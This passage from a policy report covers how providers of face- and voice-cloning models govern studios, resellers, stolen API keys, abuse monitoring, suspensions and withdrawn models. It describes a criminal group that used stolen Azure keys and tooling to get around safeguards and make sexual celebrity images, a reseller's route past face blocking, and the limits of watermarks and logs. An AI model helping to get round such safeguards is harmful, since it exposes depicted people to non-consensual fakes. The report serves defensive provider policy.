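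A leak of the general model is irreversible. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of H3 takes up about 66 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. Once somebody posts it online, it is in effect an open-weight model without a licence. This could be a commercial disaster for the provider. The leak would do the public little extra harm if the stolen model was no better than H3, but it would do a great deal if the model cloned voices much more convincingly than free models do.

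A leaked replica usually threatens fewer people, but it can do them more harm. A file that reproduces one actor can be small enough to email, and it works with tools that abusers already have. Keeping one more file secret may do little for famous women, because many LoRAs of them already circulate. An unknown actor or a child has more to lose, because the leaked file may be the only one of them. Studio footage shows the face from every angle and in good light, so the replica may be much better than one made from social media pictures.

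Technical protections help a provider control a model that runs on a studio's computers, but they give it less control than hosting the model would. The provider can encrypt the model and issue a key that expires when the project ends. Some recent data-centre processors decrypt a model only inside protected memory, which makes copying harder, though researchers with physical access to machines have broken similar protections. A studio that keeps its effects computers off the internet can't send live logs, but it can export a signed log file each week. The signature lets the provider detect later changes to the log, but not requests that a modified program never recorded.

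A better way to limit the damage is for the provider to train a network that puts one actor's younger face onto his own performance, and to install only that at the studio while keeping the general model to itself. An employee who stole the network could still fake the actor, but couldn't use it to make fake nudes of a colleague or clone her voice. The studio could work on new shots without sending them to the provider. The actor's release would have to allow the installation, because he carries most of the remaining risk.

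Alternatively, the vendor can bring its own computers and staff, as Metaphysic did for the previews on *Here*. The vendor can then keep the administrator passwords and take the machines away afterwards. This arrangement costs more than an API account, so it suits a few weeks of filming better than a year of effects work.

For longer projects, the provider can run a separate copy of the model on hosted machines reserved for one studio. The studio can control the encryption keys for its stored footage, while the provider keeps the parameters, the filters and the ability to close accounts. The studio still has to trust the provider to some extent, because the footage leaves the studio and has to be decrypted before the model can work on it. Most studios already trust outside effects companies with unfinished films, so a provider should offer the reserved copy first and install a general model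 only if the studio can explain which secret the hosted version would put at risk.

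## Resellers, stolen accounts and withdrawal of access

After approving a customer, a provider still can't be sure who is using the account. The customer may be a reseller with thousands of its own users, or a thief may have copied the customer's API key, the secret code that identifies an account to the provider's servers.

### How resellers treat real faces

ByteDance sells Seedance 2.0 through its own apps, its cloud services BytePlus and Volcengine, and other companies. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* noted that it was unclear whether CapCut's safeguards, including the block on real faces, applied to third-party APIs. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100 countries*, BytePlus places a similar restriction on companies that buy from it directly, but approved customers can use a library of more than 10,000 virtual people or get permission from real people.

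Resellers apply the real-face rule in different ways. Adobe's Firefly is the strictest. According to Adobe's *Generate videos with Seedance*, it rejects any reference image or video in which it detects a real face, and users can only describe the person in words or switch to another model. ComfyUI sends the person depicted to ByteDance's own liveness check. HeyGen, which makes video avatars, relies on its own consent and identity checks. In *Introducing Seedance 2.0 x HeyGen* (May 2026), Xiao called HeyGen the only platform where Seedance works with real, verified faces. ComfyUI now offers this too, so the claim was wrong or is out of date.

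An actor who has agreed to appear in a film therefore can't appear through Adobe, has to scan her face for ByteDance through ComfyUI, and has to pass HeyGen's checks. A smaller reseller, Renoise, advertises a way past the "face detected" error. Renoise says in *FacePass* that it reviews each face once and accepts those that the customer owns or has written consent to use, excluding celebrities, public figures and minors. This would suit a production with signed releases, but it depends on Renoise's reviewers noticing forged ones.

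Resellers can change other limits. The software company Reallusion asked ByteDance to adjust the nudity filter, and Reallusion's *Seedance 2.0 Policy & Guidelines for Wan 2.2 Animate and Seedance 2.0* describes the filter as now "more moderate", although the block on celebrities remains. Cloudflare's *Seedance 2.0* lists a watermark as an option that is off by default, though the setting probably controls only a visible mark.

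### One account, many strangers

APIYI, another reseller, runs all users of its Seedance service through a single Volcengine account, according to its *Seedance 2.0 Asset Library (Character-Consistent Video)*, so the developer can lose track of individual users. APIYI tells customers that buying the same feature directly usually involves "enterprise qualification and procurement steps", whereas APIYI needs only a token. Its *Why Does Seedance 2.0 Block Face Assets?* describes Seedance as primarily for selected customers with specific business needs, but anyone who signs up can use the web version of APIYI's face library.

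The check on real people still works because ByteDance runs it. The actor has to log in to her own Volcengine account and pass the liveness check, so neither APIYI nor its customer can do it for her. When a customer uploads a video of her, the system compares one frame per second with her verified face, and each frame has to match.

ByteDance issues a permanent code for each picture it approves. APIYI hides each user's codes from the others, but Volcengine can't limit a code to the user who obtained it. If a freelancer on a skincare advertisement accidentally publishes an actor's code, any other APIYI customer who finds it could put the actor in a different video, even though she passed the check for the advertisement. APIYI warns customers to keep the codes secret. ByteDance could fix the problem by tying each code to one end user and making it expire.

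To tell a reseller's users apart, the developer needs the reseller to identify them, though not by name. The reseller can give each user a random, permanent number and attach it to that user's requests. The developer can then count how many faces user 4,718 has uploaded, or block that user without cutting off everybody else.

### Duties a developer can pass on

A developer that can't interview every end user can make the reseller responsible for them. ElevenLabs' *OEM Terms* apply to customers who build its voices into their own products. Only businesses on the larger plans may do this, and they can't supply the service to a company that would resell it again. Their users must agree to rules at least as strict as ElevenLabs' own, and ElevenLabs can enforce those agreements itself. Resellers must promptly report unauthorised use, submit to audits and cover losses caused by their users' violations.

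These terms also let ElevenLabs suspend a single end user for possible harm to its services or its other customers. A person whose voice has been cloned is usually not a customer, so this ground doesn't usually cover harm to them. ElevenLabs' general policy fills this gap because it applies to people who come through a reseller and lets the company suspend them for any violation. A developer writing its own reseller contract should include harm to the person depicted as a ground for suspension.

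Microsoft is more specific about what customers must build. Applications that use its AI services must detect fraud when people open accounts and afterwards, give users a way to report abuse, and have strong login security. If an app offers personalised voices to the public, users may clone only their own voice. The app must generate a new script for each recording, block existing recordings, and let people remove their voice at any time. This is stricter than Microsoft's rule for its direct customers, who can upload a consent statement recorded earlier. The difference makes sense because Microsoft knows much less about an app's users than about its direct customers.

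A contract doesn't show whether the reseller keeps these promises. ElevenLabs gives at least ten business days' notice of an audit, which is enough time for a reseller to switch on a neglected check. The developer can make test purchases without notice, hiring testers to open ordinary accounts and upload pictures of volunteers who have agreed to take part but haven't completed the consent check. The testers can also try one volunteer's approved code from another volunteer's account, and send the reseller a complaint to see how long it takes to reach the developer.

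A handful of tests can easily miss occasional failures. If a reseller fails to apply the check to 5% of uploads, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of finding at least one failure, and 60 tests have a 95% chance. Testers can test nudity filters with computer-generated adults, as Daffalla and colleagues did, but should not test the block on child abuse imagery, for the legal reasons given earlier.

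### The theft of Azure customers' keys

In July 2024, Microsoft's security staff learned that someone was using a customer's stolen key to make sexualised images of celebrities. They revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. Microsoft said the keys belonged to Azure customers who had left them exposed on a public platform.

In the group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139, some members wrote software for getting into AI services and around their safeguards, others adapted it and sold access, often at several price levels, and the buyers made the images. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024 and got an order to seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025 it named four developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam (Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative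 AI* (2025)). It also prepared criminal referrals.

The images came from DALL-E, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. The first hosted version of DALL-E 2 had a good record, but hosting protects a model only while its users are the people the provider approved.

Microsoft presents the lawsuit as a strong deterrent. After the seizure, members of the group blamed one another in messages to Microsoft's lawyers, which helped investigators identify defendants. Some also published the lawyers' personal details. The seizure disrupted the group, but Microsoft did not publish counts of abusive images from before and after it. The group had also targeted other companies' services, so some of its customers may have moved to those.

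These thieves had to work to get around Azure's blocks on celebrities and sexual content. A key stolen from a studio whose nudity filter was already off would have saved them that work. Customers who have passed the most checks may therefore be the most attractive targets for key theft, because their filters are relaxed.

If the provider ties permissions to particular faces, a thief with the studio's key could make nude images only of the one actor who had agreed to a love scene. To reduce the risk to her, the provider should switch on her nudity permission only for the days when artists are working on the scene.

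The provider can also make a stolen key less useful. ElevenLabs' *ElevenAPI Terms* tell customers to limit each key's volume, duration and network addresses where such limits are available and appropriate, and forbid them to put keys in web pages or mobile apps. The provider should set these limits itself for keys with relaxed permissions. It could reject requests from outside the studio's network and make each key expire after a week.

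A daily limit matters most when nobody is monitoring the account. The effects studio in the earlier example is allowed to make 10,000 clips in three months, or about 110 a day. Without a daily limit, a thief who gets the key on Friday evening could use the entire allowance by Monday morning. A limit of 300 clips a day would leave room for busy days but hold the thief to 900 over the weekend.

ElevenLabs treats everything done with a customer's key as the customer's own act, even if the customer didn't authorise it, unless a security failure at ElevenLabs was to blame. This gives customers a reason to protect their keys, but it only settles who is responsible under the contract. Someone else may have made the image, so a provider shouldn't tell a victim or the police that a studio abused her just because the request came from the studio's account.

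### What a provider can watch without seeing the film

A provider can spot unusual activity on an account without reading scripts. Software can convert each uploaded face or voice into a list of numbers, group similar lists and report only how many different people it found. It should count only the faces and voices a customer wants to reproduce or alter, since a single crowd scene can contain hundreds of faces. The lists may count as biometric data under laws like Illinois's, so the provider should get permission for this check and delete the lists when the project ends.

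The provider can check these counts against the stated purpose and the cast list. A burst of requests after the delivery date, or from a country where none of the listed subcontractors works, is also worth asking about. The software can flag these without staff listening to any dialogue.

Blocked requests are another useful signal. ElevenLabs counts even a failed attempt to break its rules as a violation. A filter can record that it blocked a request for nudity without storing the picture. But a horror production will trigger a violence filter far more often than a dubbing company, so the provider should compare each account with others doing similar work.

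No provider appears to have published how often these signals find abuse or how many honest customers they flag. The Grok data described earlier suggest that counting each account's requests should find the few heavy users, but the many who appeared only once would be much harder to spot, because one request hardly changes an account's pattern.

Victims can find misuse that the software misses. ElevenLabs has a form for people who believe someone has used their voice without consent. Microsoft asks people reporting abuse to include details returned with the API call, if possible, but only the customer who made the call is likely to have them. A victim normally has a link, a file or a recording of a phone message, and should be able to submit it without opening an account.

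The provider then has to find out who made it. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes an invisible watermark that ByteDance adds to Seedance videos, meant to identify them even after people share or alter them elsewhere, but gives no figures for how often this works.

The best published evidence for tracing comes from the stolen keys case. Microsoft attaches a record of origin, called Content Credentials, to images made with its AI. It reports that these records helped investigators establish where many of the images came from, but doesn't say what share they couldn't trace. The thieves' software also saved images to a computer in Virginia, and copies from there would be more likely to have kept their records than copies from social networks, which often strip them out. Knowing that an image came from Azure doesn't identify the account,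 so investigators still need logs.

Resellers add another step to tracing a video. If a watermark in a Seedance video contained an account number, every video made through APIYI would lead to the same account, and ByteDance would have to ask APIYI which user was responsible. The contract should therefore require resellers to keep records for at least as long as the developer does and to answer such questions within a day.

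A provider could test its monitoring by recording how it first learned of each confirmed case of abuse. If victims reported 40 out of 50 cases before the software flagged them, the alerts aren't working well, even if staff review many alerts.

### Suspension and appeal

The right response depends on how strong the evidence is and how much damage could happen while staff investigate. The deadlines below are suggestions.

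| Step | When to use it | How fast | What the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Something unusual but possibly innocent, such as an extra voice | Ask within one working day and allow two for an answer | All approved work |
| Disable a key | The key appears online or an unknown network uses it | Automatically, within minutes | The account, with a new key after an identity check |
| Suspend | A credible report or other evidence of fraud or a non-consensual fake | Within an hour for one likeness, the same day for an account | Access to finished, undisputed files |
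| Terminate | Staff confirm deliberate abuse, or the customer won't explain serious evidence | Within ten working days of suspension, or at once for sexual images of children | The right to appeal |
| Report to police | Child abuse imagery, a threat to someone's safety, or a fraud in progress | Immediately | Not applicable |

ElevenLabs separates keys from accounts and can disable a single key without the notice period its contract may require for a wider suspension. It warns the customer first where practicable, and promises to restore access promptly once the problem is solved. If a key is stolen, the provider should disable it before telephoning the studio, because waiting for a reply gives the thief more time.

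Before closing an account, the provider should copy the relevant logs to secure storage, because some companies delete logs after 30 days and a police request can easily take longer. Child abuse imagery goes to the official hotline as well as the police where the law requires it. If the victim of a fake nude is an adult and nobody is in immediate danger, the provider should normally ask her before contacting the police. She may not want an investigation, particularly if the person responsible is her husband or boss.

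Mistaken suspensions are expensive for a film, and automated ones are the most likely to be mistaken. Runway, which also sells ByteDance's Seedance, warns that repeatedly submitting a blocked input may lead to automatic suspension, but ByteDance runs the filter that blocks it. An artist who keeps retrying an approved actor's face could lose a Runway account because of ByteDance's error. Providers should ask the customer about repeated blocks before suspending an account, unless the blocked material is clearly abusive.

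Runway accepts appeals by email, and ElevenLabs explains how to appeal when it notifies a customer of a penalty. As with refused permissions, someone other than the original decision-maker should decide the appeal, and a studio in the middle of a production should get an answer within one working day. The notice should name the request or likeness in question so that the studio knows which clip to explain.

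People who use a reseller can easily end up with nobody to appeal to. When ElevenLabs suspends an end user under its reseller terms, it promises to notify the reseller but has no duty to support the user directly. The developer should require resellers to forward the notice to the user and any appeal to the developer, and it should answer the appeal itself if it made the decision.

### VibeVoice and the copies

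A hosted provider can also withdraw a feature from everyone almost at once. ByteDance did this with uploads of photos of real people, according to Trivium China's *ByteDance stops uploads of human photos for seedance 2.0* (2026). Microsoft had much less success when it tried to withdraw an open-weight model the previous year.

Microsoft released VibeVoice, which generates long conversations between several voices, on 25 August 2025. On 5 September, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the speech code. It didn't describe the misuse. In an earlier version of the notice, Microsoft had presented the removal as temporary.

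By then volunteers had already made a backup. They needed no permission because Microsoft had published VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it. In 2026 AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* offered the models together with the missing code, restored from a community version. The larger model, which Microsoft had also taken down, is available in a newer format that should be easier to use with common AI software (Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*). It can generate up to 45 minutes of speech with four speakers.

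One of the copies on Hugging Face still includes Microsoft's original description of its safeguards. These include an inaudible watermark and request logs that Microsoft planned to search for patterns of abuse. Neither safeguard is reliable once the model runs on somebody else's computer.

The withdrawal was also incomplete. In mid-2026 Microsoft itself still offered the smaller of the two original models for download, and its *VibeVoice* page showed 35,100 downloads. Removing the code may have put off some people who didn't know where to find a copy, but nobody has measured whether misuse fell.

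Microsoft had more control over its next model. In December 2025 it published VibeVoice-Realtime, a faster model with a fixed set of voices to reduce the risk of deepfakes. Anyone who wants a different voice has to ask the company. The same download page showed 649,000 downloads for this model, more than 18 times as many as for the older one. Its speed and small size may explain much of the difference, but many people evidently wanted it even without built-in voice cloning.
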